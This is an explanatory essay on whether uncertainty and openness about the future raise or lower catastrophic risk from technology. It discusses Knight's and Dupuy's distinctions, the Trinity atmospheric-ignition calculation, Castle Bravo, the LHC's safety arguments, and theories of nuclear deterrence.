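# Whether uncertainty and openness about the future add to or reduce catastrophic risk from advanced technology

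## What uncertainty and openness mean, and how they could raise or lower risk

Catastrophic risk from technology is the chance that it will cause harm on a very large scale. The most extreme case is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Scientists and governments have argued about such dangers since the first atomic bombs, in disputes over gene splicing, the ozone layer, particle colliders, artificial intelligence and mirror bacteria (so far hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's ordinary molecules). In most of these disputes, decision-makers did not know what the technology would do. In some, the outcome was arguably not yet settled, because it depended on choices nobody had made.

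People disagree about whether uncertainty and openness about the future make catastrophe more or less likely. Some think that doubt makes people careful and that an unsettled future leaves room to correct mistakes. Others think that doubt gives people a reason to delay safeguards until after they have taken steps they cannot undo. They disagree partly because both sides use "uncertainty" for several conditions with different causes and remedies.

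### Known odds, missing knowledge and unsettled facts

In ordinary speech, and in the phrase "catastrophic risk", risk means the chance of harm. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight used the word more narrowly, for situations in which someone knows, by calculation or from past records, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. His standard example is fire insurance. An insurer with thousands of policies cannot tell which houses will burn this year, but it can estimate how many will and treat the losses as a regular cost of business.

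Uncertainty is lack of knowledge about what will happen or how likely it is. Knight's example is a manufacturer considering whether to expand his factory. He estimates how the expansion will go and has some sense of how good his estimate is, but there are too few similar ventures for him to calculate the odds that he is wrong. Knight thought this case differed from insurance only in degree, since no two insured houses are exactly alike and hardly any business decision is wholly without precedent.

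Indeterminacy is different because the future itself is unsettled, so more knowledge would not remove the doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Future Contingents* (2006) traces the classic example, tomorrow's sea battle, to Aristotle. Suppose the admirals have not decided whether to fight and nothing else fixes what they will do. A spy who read every order and thought in both fleets tonight would still not learn whether there will be a battle, because there is no such fact to find.

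Philosophers disagree about whether the future is ever unsettled in this way. *The Open Future* (Loss 2019) describes followers of Aristotle who deny that statements about such events have a determinate truth value, followers of William of Ockham who think the statements are already true or false, and philosophers such as David Lewis who explain the openness of the future without treating it as a feature of reality itself. Decisions about technology rarely require settling this dispute. It matters more that indeterminacy is not just a more severe form of ignorance. Knight thought that the odds of a fair die rest on real indeterminateness. In his view, we are confident that each face has a one in six chance because we know positively that there is no reason for one to come up rather than another. If he was right, an outcome can be unsettled even when its odds are known.

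A future is open when people can still reach several outcomes and change course between them. Residents of a town on a well-surveyed flood plain can build a levee, move uphill or accept the occasional flood, and they know fairly well what each choice will bring, so their future is open and well understood. If an undetected asteroid is already too close to deflect, the future is closed and unknown. The outcome of a die in mid-air may be undecided in Knight's sense, but it isn't open, because nobody can steer the die.

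Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with uncertainty*, complain that forecasters confuse these conditions. Scenario writers sometimes explain the variety of possible futures by saying that people have yet to make the future, and sometimes by saying that people are unable to know it. Their climate example shows the difference. Projections of the time put warming by 2100 at between 1.5 and 6 °C, and about half of that spread came from not knowing which policies governments would adopt. Better climate physics could narrow the other half. The policy half would narrow only as governments acted, so a government could not resolve it by waiting for scientists.

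### Dupuy's three reasons

In a 2005 talk at Stanford, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argued that doubt about technological catastrophe is more than ignorance. Each such disaster would be a one-off event, so there are no frequencies to count. He also thought that further research could not be relied on to resolve the doubt, because it comes from how certain systems work and from our place within them. He gave three reasons.

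Ecosystems can absorb a great deal of stress and recover, but only up to a threshold, a level of exposure beyond which damage becomes sudden and large. Past it they collapse or turn into something else, possibly much less hospitable to people. Dupuy remarks that an engineer who designed a machine like this would lose his job, since the alarm goes off only when it is too late. He concludes that in a cost-benefit analysis there seem to be no costs to count far from the threshold, and close to it the only sensible rule is not to cross. Dupuy and Grinbaum add that this differs from chaos, in which tiny measurement errors grow into large prediction errors. A tipping point depends on how the system's possible paths are laid out, so an observer with an incomplete model will not find it even with excellent measurements of the system's present state.

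That explains well why warnings come late, but it is a weaker argument that the uncertainty is more than ignorance. A threshold is a fact about the system, so someone with a complete enough model could find it beforehand.

The second reason concerns technical systems, where early success leads to more success. If one of two rival designs of about equal merit wins a few early customers, it attracts suppliers, which lowers its price and brings in more customers. Twenty years later everyone uses it and the result looks inevitable, although a small accident at the start could have led the industry to adopt the other design. Dupuy concludes that nobody could have foreseen the path, and that it may be a catastrophic one. He calls uncertainty "objective" when no finite being could ever overcome it, though he concedes that an infinite calculator could predict even the fall of a die. Objective uncertainty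 in this sense lies somewhere between plain ignorance and indeterminacy.

His third reason is that it is logically impossible to predict today what people will discover only later, because predicting the content of a discovery would mean having already made it. Any forecast that depends on future knowledge fails for the same reason. Dupuy illustrates this with a financial bubble. If traders knew the date of the crash, they would sell at once, and the crash would come on the day of the announcement. The example actually shows a different point, that a public forecast can change what it forecasts, but this matters as much for technology. The logical argument still allows many forecasts. A research funder cannot describe next decade's discovery but can form a view about whether a well-equipped laboratory will make it.

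### How a defender of Savage would answer

Dupuy directed his argument against the American statistician Leonard Savage. After Savage published *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954, most economists stopped treating Knight's distinction as important. Savage regarded a probability as a measure of one person's opinion, which that person's choices reveal.

Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain the underlying idea with a bet, an approach that dates back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s. John names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if a certain politician wins re-election. Patrick then decides whether John must buy or sell the ticket at that price. John may have to overpay if he names too high a price, or sell the ticket for less than it is worth if he names too low a price, so he does best to name the price he thinks is fair. If that is $25, his probability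 is one in four, even though the election will happen only once. Savage replaced money bets with preferences among any actions. He proved that people whose preferences obey seven axioms behave as if they assigned a probability to every event and chose the action with the best expected result. The reasoning is the same whatever the source of the doubt, so it applies both to a horse race that hasn't been run and to one that finished an hour ago, as long as the bettor hasn't heard the result.

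A defender of Savage can therefore accept all three of Dupuy's reasons and deny that they bear on choice. If a threshold's location is unknown, or small accidents decide an industry's path, the defender can assign a probability to each possible location or path and count the damage at each. Refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid the problem, because an official who permits a dangerous experiment still acts as if the chance of disaster were low enough to accept. Knight conceded much of this. He wrote that for a single decision taken on its own merits, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. But he thought sensible people rarely view a decision in such isolation unless their whole fortune or their life is at stake. An existential catastrophe would put that much at stake for everyone at once, and no insurer could spread the loss across a wider group of cases.

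Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, illustrated one of two remaining difficulties in 1961 with bets on urns. One urn holds red and black balls in equal numbers, and another holds them in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, and no single probability of drawing red from the second urn is consistent with that preference. The statistician Howard Raiffa replied that such people need teaching. Zappia (2021) examined Savage's letters in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* and found him less dismissive than Raiffa. Ellsberg reported that Savage had deliberately broken his own axioms when tested in 1958, and Savage never denied it. In print, Savage called vagueness a truth, "sometimes unpleasant but not to be escaped by a new theory."

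The other difficulty seems more serious for catastrophes. Savage's reasoner starts from a list of possible states of the world, each described fully enough to show what every action would lead to. In *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding the PP*, the sociologist Brian Wynne (2019) uses "ignorance" for when people do not know some of the key effects, and so do not know which questions to ask. The first lesson in the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which draws on a large set of historical cases, is the need to acknowledge ignorance as well as uncertainty and risk. One can add an entry to Savage's list for "something nobody has thought of" and give it a number, but nobody can then say which action would make it worse, so the number gives little guidance.

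Savage's defender is right that people can and must act on doubts of every kind, and that assigning a probability is a disciplined way to do so. But this does not make the probability well founded, since two careful people can satisfy every one of Savage's axioms while one puts the chance of a disaster at one in ten and the other at one in a thousand. Savage's approach is also compatible with a distinction that is very important in practice, between doubts that will shrink if people wait and doubts that will not.

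### The two claims

The argument that uncertainty and openness reduce risk starts from the premise that a society can correct its mistakes while several futures remain possible. Economists call the value of keeping a choice available until more is known "option value", and it gives a reason for restraint. For example, a town that drains a marsh cannot get it back. Even if draining looks slightly better on today's evidence, waiting a year may be wiser because the town could then use next year's evidence to decide. Waiting loses this advantage if no new evidence is coming, or if the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of the evidence.

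Uncertainty may also restrain people directly. A leader who fears a disaster enough but does not know exactly where it begins has to leave a wide margin of safety. If he knew, he could go right up to that point. Dupuy ends his talk with a similar idea from his account of deterrence, that the thing which threatens us may be "our only salvation". If the future is open, a frightening forecast published early enough can also help prevent what it predicts, because people respond to forecasts.

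The opposing claim is that uncertainty and openness raise the risk of catastrophe. People who profit from a dangerous activity can demand proof of the danger before they stop, and there will be none while the uncertainty lasts. If the threshold for disaster is hidden, there is no warning as it approaches, so each year without disaster looks like evidence of safety. According to Wynne, when officials do admit to scientific uncertainty, their audience takes them to mean that a little more research will bring control. But Dupuy and Grinbaum point out that learning more can uncover complications which show that earlier mastery was partly an illusion. Openness also adds risk because people who are free to correct a course are equally free to abandon a safe one, and a single irreversible step can end that freedom for everybody.

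It is unclear how much of the delay is caused by doubt. Dupuy and Grinbaum suggest that the wide range of climate projections may have had a paralysing effect. In his talk, Dupuy calls uncertainty "at most an alibi" and argues that people fail to act because they cannot believe in a catastrophe even when they know it is coming. He cites the English researcher David Fleming's observation that communities recognise a danger only to the extent that they think solutions exist. Successful prevention makes the problem worse, because the disaster never happens and the effort then looks wasted. If Dupuy is right, neither more research nor certainty would shorten the delay. He offers examples but does not test his explanation. Distinguishing disbelief from honest doubt would require cases in which the evidence changed but the interests involved did not.

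### Four questions for any case

Neither claim can be true of every technology, because each depends on conditions that hold only in some cases. Asking four questions helps identify those conditions.

1. Can anyone undo the step? An irreversible step is an action whose effects nobody can reverse in time or at a bearable cost. A government can shut a factory. It cannot recall an organism that has begun to multiply in the wild. The argument from correction applies to the factory and fails for the organism.

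2. Does evidence arrive before the harm? Some dangers yield to learning by waiting, which means finding out through time and research without using the technology more widely. Others yield only to learning by doing, where people find out by building or using the thing, and the trial is itself an exposure. Where there is a threshold, the first clear evidence may be the damage.

3. Who is uncertain about what? A physicist may doubt a calculation, a general may doubt how his enemy will respond, and a minister may be ignorant of something that his own scientists know. These doubts work differently. A general's doubt about retaliation may hold him back, while his doubt about whether an attack has already begun may push him to fire.

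4. Does waiting carry dangers of its own? Delay can prolong a harm that the technology would have cured, or hand the lead to a less careful rival. It can also let a choice lapse. Lock-in, a state of the world that later people can no longer change, sometimes comes about because nobody acted while the alternatives were still cheap.

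## Bomb tests and particle colliders: when the safety calculation may be wrong

Nobody can safely test whether an experiment will destroy the planet, so physicists have to work out the risk beforehand. They did this for the first atomic bomb and, half a century later, for large particle colliders. Each time they concluded that there was nothing to fear, and on present evidence they were right. But a safety argument can contain an unnoticed mistake. If the calculated risk is tiny, the chance of such a mistake may matter far more than the calculated figure.

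### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss atomic weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which would heat the neighbouring air and might cause more fusion there, until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, travelled east to discuss the idea with the physicist Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that further experiments were needed to confirm that the air could not ignite.

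Hans Bethe, the future head of theory at Los Alamos, was satisfied much sooner. In a 1991 interview that Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled looking at the problem and finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

The best-known version of the calculation is a secret report that Teller wrote with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in 1946, a year after Trinity, the first bomb test. It may differ in detail from the reasoning that physicists relied on in 1945. The three men compared how fast fusion would release energy in heated air with how fast the air would radiate energy away. If the loss is faster at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

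"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimated the energy gained by assuming that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the amount released when two nitrogen nuclei fuse into magnesium and helium. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the report assumed that any two nuclei would fuse if they touched with enough energy to overcome the repulsion between their positive charges. For slower nuclei, it used George Gamow's formula for the chance that two nuclei get past the repulsion anyway. It estimated the energy lost by calculating how quickly hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays when other charged particles deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.

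They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, goes through their calculation and puts the ratio in the thousands at lower temperatures but at only 1.6 in the worst case. That margin is thin, but it was not the only protection. The worst case requires a temperature of billions of degrees throughout a ball of air 57 metres in radius, and by the essay's estimate the Trinity bomb was about a hundred million times too weak to heat that much air. The hot electrons would also lose energy to light passing among them, which increases the margin.

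Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They still allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. Because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support, they called for more work. Wiescher and Langanke read the report's abstract as leaving open a danger from much larger bombs, but their quotation omits the next sentence, where the three physicists wrote that energy lost to light would make a chain reaction in air impossible even with such bombs.

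The measurements came later, in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to find out how often nuclei such as nitrogen fuse. Alexander Zucker, who worked on it, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the data were of interest. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than was assumed in the 1946 calculation. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked what it would take to ignite the oceans. They concluded that it would take a bomb of twenty million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains.

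It is hard to say what odds anyone accepted in 1945. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 and reported that he had approved the test after calculating the chance of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Other retellings give three in a million, which is nine times as high. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance of disaster at all.

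People now often say the scientists gambled with the world, as Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, did in a comment on a petition about the pace of AI development. The LessWrong essay replies that calculations had ruled out Teller's idea before the test, and its account of the physics supports that. Still, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses before the Trinity test, so the physicists' confidence in the result depended on how much they trusted the argument.

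### Castle Bravo

Eight years after the ignition report, designers at the same laboratory got a different calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States detonated a Los Alamos hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers' best guess was a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb produced 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the prediction as five to six megatons and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives it as six to seven, but all three sources give the actual yield as 15.

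The mistake concerned the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, which the designers expected to react. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which they treated as inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) attributes most of the bomb's energy to the lithium-7. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

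The upper limit of 8 megatons gave no protection because the designers had calculated it on the assumption that lithium-7 did not matter. Such an error range covers doubts about the quantities in a model, but not factors the model leaves out. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had been more careful, choosing the more dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. This is good practice, but it helps only with doubts people know they have, and the Bravo designers seem to have had none about lithium-7.

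Bravo's yield was two and a half times the best estimate. An error that large in the ignition report would have more than used up its worst-case safety factor of 1.6. The comparison is loose, since the two calculations dealt with different things, but it shows how much the other protections against ignition mattered. The most important was that no bomb could heat enough air.

### The argument from cosmic rays

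The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started, critics worried that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. They also worried about "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more strangelets, and about a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand at the speed of light.

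Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, answered these fears on CERN's behalf. They relied mainly on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have struck the Earth throughout its history. A cosmic-ray proton with an energy of 10^17 electronvolts hits a proton at rest about as violently as two LHC protons collide head-on. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least that energy have hit the Earth. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would see about 10^17 collisions over its planned life, so cosmic rays have already produced the LHC's planned total on Earth about a hundred thousand times over. On the Sun, they have done so about a billion times. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) separately estimated that the Earth has had about 600,000 times as many such collisions as ten years of LHC running would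 produce, which agrees with the first estimate to within a factor of a few.

This is powerful evidence because it does not require physicists to know what a collision might produce. But it does not fully cover colliders, where two protons that meet head-on can produce something slow enough to stay on Earth. When a cosmic ray hits a proton at rest, whatever comes out is moving fast and might pass straight through the planet.

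Ellis and colleagues filled the gap by asking which black holes could be dangerous. Physicists expect microscopic black holes to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, though nobody has observed this radiation directly. If some did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, and matter in the Earth or the Sun would stop them. Billions would have built up there by now without visible harm. Neutral ones could pass through the Earth but not through white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser. If theory allowed a black hole to consume the Earth quickly, it would also consume these stars quickly, yet some of the stars astronomers see are very old. The review concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

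*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of whether a court could have stopped the collider, points out that CERN's safety argument had changed. In 2003 its safety group relied on black holes evaporating through Hawking radiation. In 2008 the emphasis moved to cosmic rays and, in the underlying analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, to eight particular white dwarfs. The change is not damning in itself, because some theorists had proposed using colliders to test Hawking radiation, and it would be awkward to rest an experiment's safety on something the experiment might disprove. It is harder to defend the decision of CERN's scientific policy committee to call the 2008 result "proof". The 2008 safety review was also not very independent, since four of its five authors worked at CERN and one of them, Mangano, had co-written the underlying analysis.

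### What a safety report leaves out

When a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The argument might not be sound, so Ord and colleagues thought it naive for a reader to accept the figure as it stands.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The rules of probability then give

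P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and it is the only figure the report gives. Suppose it is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The first term of the sum is then 0.999 × one in a billion, and the second is one in a thousand × one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The same correction would hardly change a calculated risk of one in ten.

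The formula also applies when experts call a disaster impossible. At most, they have shown that P(X|A) is zero, and the second term of the sum remains.

To judge whether one in a thousand is a fair guess for the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals, which estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that the leading ones do. Ord and colleagues divide possible failures into three kinds. The calculation may contain a slip, as when a spacecraft was lost at Mars in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. The model may leave something out, as at Castle Bravo. Or the background theory may be inadequate. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, far too young, because nobody yet knew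 that radioactivity keeps it warm.

A safety analysis for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York, put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom identified a flaw. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if planets were often destroyed, the only observers would be on those that had survived.

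### How far the estimate should move

The least certain number in the example is the chance of disaster if the argument fails. A mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe does not usually mean that the bridge will fall. Ord and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that extra doubt could just as well lower the risk as raise it. They reply that when the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. That settles the direction of the correction but not its size, which depends heavily on the last two numbers:

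| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Overall chance, with a calculated risk of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | about 2 in a billion |

The Brookhaven case shows that experts can miss a real flaw in an important safety argument. But when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so finding the flaw did not uncover a danger. The two guesses also have to refer to the same kind of failure. Arithmetic errors are common, but most would not change a safety conclusion. A failure that removed every reason for thinking an experiment safe would be much rarer.

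Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the overall chance of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume the chance was that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that CERN's report should not be the last word.

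A collider could cause a black hole disaster only if it made black holes that lost their charge, grew quickly and did not evaporate. Ellis and colleagues knew of no consistent theory in which stable black holes would also become neutral. A flaw in the argument about white dwarfs would not make any of these conditions true. A figure below 0.15 percent therefore does not seem especially bold, though it is still a judgement and not a measurement.

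Additional arguments help in a different way, by making the whole case less likely to fail. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, as the last row of the table shows. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case like this. Two of their arguments fit together particularly well, because the argument from cosmic rays is strongest if the argument that black holes evaporate fails. The process that would strip a black hole of its charge depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. If that physics is wrong and black holes do not evaporate, they probably keep their charge, and then the Earth would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made. The same few people can still overlook the same problem in all their arguments, so Ord and colleagues recommend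 that others repeat the calculations and that a separate team try to show that the danger is real.

### When a danger is merely possible

A critic could object that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because no argument can prove with certainty that an act won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to end the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The two possibilities cancel out, so there is no reason to hold on to the pencil.

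This answer works for pencils, but colliders are different. Physicists had described specific ways a collider might do harm, in theories that some of them took seriously, and nobody had a comparable account of how leaving it switched off would destroy the Earth. Whether someone has described how a danger could occur is therefore a reasonable test of whether it deserves investigation, though not of how much investigation is enough.

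Safety is harder to establish when more is at stake. Ord and colleagues counted only people then alive. If the loss also included a quadrillion future lives, the same limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require a chance of disaster below one in a trillion, and few arguments are that reliable. Philosophers call the general problem "Pascal's mugging", in which someone who claims a large enough harm can demand almost any sacrifice, however unlikely the claim. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers this objection to the principle that larger possible harms deserve attention at lower probabilities. It replies that the claimed chances of disaster from artificial intelligence are very far from tiny, which is fair but doesn't solve the problem for colliders. Multiplying deaths by probabilities is not enough to determine when to stop checking, so people have to decide when further checks are no longer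 worth the effort.

### Tiny probabilities for new technologies

The chance of winning a lottery may be well below one in a million, and that figure can be trusted because it is a risk in Knight's narrow sense. But for a new technology that might cause a catastrophe on its first use, a very small probability estimate rests entirely on an argument.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. That figure may be right if accepted physics is correct and has been applied correctly. But for the overall chance of disaster to be that low, the chance that the safety argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is wrong, would also have to be below 10^-40. No one has grounds for that much confidence in their own reasoning. The collider's safe record since then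 doesn't justify it either, because more than a decade without disaster is what everyone would expect even if the risk were one in a million. Tegmark and Bostrom also noted that people can examine such a record only if they have survived.

A one-in-a-billion estimate of the risk of disaster from a new technology is therefore best read as "very unlikely, if this argument holds". Making the calculation more precise adds almost nothing, because the main doubt is whether the argument is sound. A second argument from different premises can help much more, as can measuring a quantity that the first argument assumed. Someone who calculates that disaster is virtually certain may also have made a mistake, and allowing for that lowers the estimate.

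Few new technologies have an equivalent of cosmic rays, which have been running a natural version of collider experiments for billions of years. For some, such as mirror bacteria, there may be no reliable risk estimate to correct, in which case decision-makers need other rules. But researchers can often check part of a safety argument without running the dangerous experiment. Oak Ridge's accelerator, built several years after Trinity, measured how nitrogen fuses without putting the atmosphere at risk.

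## Nuclear deterrence: whether an uncertain future has prevented war

Some people who study nuclear war think that a small chance of catastrophe has kept the peace. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within ten years a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers disarmed drastically. The economist Thomas Schelling recalled in his 2005 Nobel lecture, which Dupuy quotes in *The War That Must Not Occur*, that nobody had seemed to find Snow's claim extravagant.

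The usual explanation for the long peace is deterrence, in which a country persuades its enemies that they would lose more than they could gain by attacking. Schelling and Dupuy both argue that deterrence depends on uncertainty, but they mean different things by this, and Dupuy's claim is much stronger.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

From the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after a surprise attack, a condition strategists call mutually assured destruction. It made an all-out attack suicidal, but it also made it hard to threaten war believably over anything smaller. If Soviet troops had seized West Berlin and an American president had responded with all-out war, his own country would have been destroyed, so Soviet leaders could reasonably have doubted that he would do it.

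In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) suggested a threat that does not require anyone to choose a suicidal war. The threatening country takes a step that might lead to war whether or not its leaders want one, so the final decision is "not altogether under the threatener's control". War could start because of a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread manoeuvre, or it could grow out of a small battle.

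To see why this can work, suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker would gain 10 by taking the city and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If the attacker is sure the defender will back down, it expects to gain 10 by attacking. But if attacking brings a 2% chance of a war that neither side chooses, the expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, twice the value of the city. Any chance above about 1% would be enough to deter. The same arithmetic explains why the threat is believable. If the defender would lose 30 with the city and 1,000 in a war, starting a war would be foolish, but running a 2% chance of one, an expected loss of 20, could be worthwhile.

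Schelling used this idea to explain why Western troops were stationed in Europe in numbers too small to stop a Soviet invasion. He compared them to a series of tripwires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so the daily probability of all-out war would rise as the invader moved from one wire to the next. He also saw an advantage if the threat failed because the enemy had gone too far to turn back. A country that had threatened certain war would then have to fight or lose its credibility, while one that had threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war would still have nineteen-to-one odds of avoiding it.

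The danger has to be real. Schelling's example is a man in a rowing boat who says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both". His companion won't believe him, but will be more impressed if he starts rocking the boat. The enemy must also be able to end the danger by giving way, because a risk that stays the same whatever the enemy does gives it no reason to hold back. If the threatener creates the risk immediately, to force the enemy to undo something it has already done, the risk must be small enough to leave the enemy time to comply. Schelling imagined exposing both sides to a 1% chance of disaster for every week of refusal. After ten weeks, the cumulative chance of disaster would be close to 10%.

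Schelling's argument shows that a small risk of war can deter an opponent, but it does not show that leaders can keep the risk small, since either side can raise it. Schelling admitted that the opponent may stand firm in the hope that the threatener backs down, which turns the dispute into a contest of nerves. Dupuy thinks that planners who try to end a war by escalating it make the same mistake as someone who expects to win an auction by bidding a little higher each time. He cites the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who saw no move that would in theory stop such escalation.

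### Dupuy's fixed future

Dupuy doubts that ordinary strategic reasoning can explain why nuclear deterrence works, if it does. In *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, Dupuy (2021) argues that the threat to retaliate is not only unbelievable but also impossible to demonstrate without deterrence having failed. Courts deter crime partly because some people break the law and everyone sees them punished, whereas nobody has ever seen a country retaliate for a nuclear attack. In *MAD Thinking*, a review of Dupuy's work, Bryar (2024) summarises this "prudential paradox": deterrence has to work perfectly, but if it does, it stops deterring.

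Some earlier thinkers had tried to explain deterrence without the threat to retaliate. David Lewis argued that a country's ability to retaliate deters by itself, whatever its leaders intend, just as sensible people stay away from tigers. Bernard Brodie, one of the first theorists of nuclear strategy, thought deterrence worked well partly because people feared it might fail in some great crisis. Dupuy tries to explain how this fear could deter.

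Dupuy starts with the way people picture time, which he calls "occurring time". In this picture, the future branches like a tree, and people choose among the branches. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts. If people act, they take another branch, but it remains true that the disaster could have happened. *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* gives the example of rush-hour traffic reports, which have much the same purpose and steer drivers away from the busiest roads. If enough drivers listen, the jam is smaller than it would have been.

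Dupuy objects to branching time mainly because it does not move people to act. If a catastrophe is merely possible, it might also not happen, and people assume they are on a safe branch. The philosopher Henri Bergson recalled that before August 1914 a European war had seemed to him both probable and impossible. When it came, he was struck by how easily it became reality.

Dupuy's alternative is "projected time", in which the future is as fixed as the past. People act on the future they expect, and their actions bring it about. Dupuy calls a future that fits this loop a "fixed point". His best example is postwar French economic planning. The planners wanted a picture of the future that was attractive and credible enough for people to act on and so make it come true.

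A catastrophe doesn't fit the loop so easily. If everyone expects a nuclear war and therefore avoids every provocation, no war happens, so the expectation was false and there was no future disaster to fear. If everyone is instead certain of peace, nobody has anything to fear, and the restraint that kept the peace disappears.

To escape this, Dupuy puts the catastrophe into the fixed future as an accident with a very small probability, ε. He concludes that deterrence works with probability 1−ε because there is a probability ε that it will fail. If ε were zero, the future would contain no catastrophe and deterrence would lose its force. He insists that war and peace both belong to the same fixed future until one of them happens, rather than being alternative branches. He compares this to superposition in quantum mechanics. On this view, the uncertainty about which will happen is a case of indeterminacy.

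Dupuy recommends what he calls "enlightened doomsaying", in which people regard the catastrophe as their fate so that they find the will to keep putting it off. He borrows a parable from the German philosopher Günther Anders, in which Noah, tired of being ignored, dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that he is mourning them and that they died tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build an ark so that the prophecy "may become false".

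Although he defends deterrence, he considers merely possessing a nuclear arsenal that could kill a billion people a moral abomination. In projected time, whatever can happen does happen, so he concludes that a country with such an arsenal has, in a sense, already killed those people.

### Does the argument need a new theory of time?

Dupuy concludes that nuclear deterrence works with probability 1−ε because it fails with probability ε. In ordinary probability theory, the word "because" adds nothing, since anything that fails with probability ε works with probability 1−ε. Dupuy concedes that his conclusion would be a tautology in branching time, but argues that it is not one in projected time, where it is false when ε is zero.

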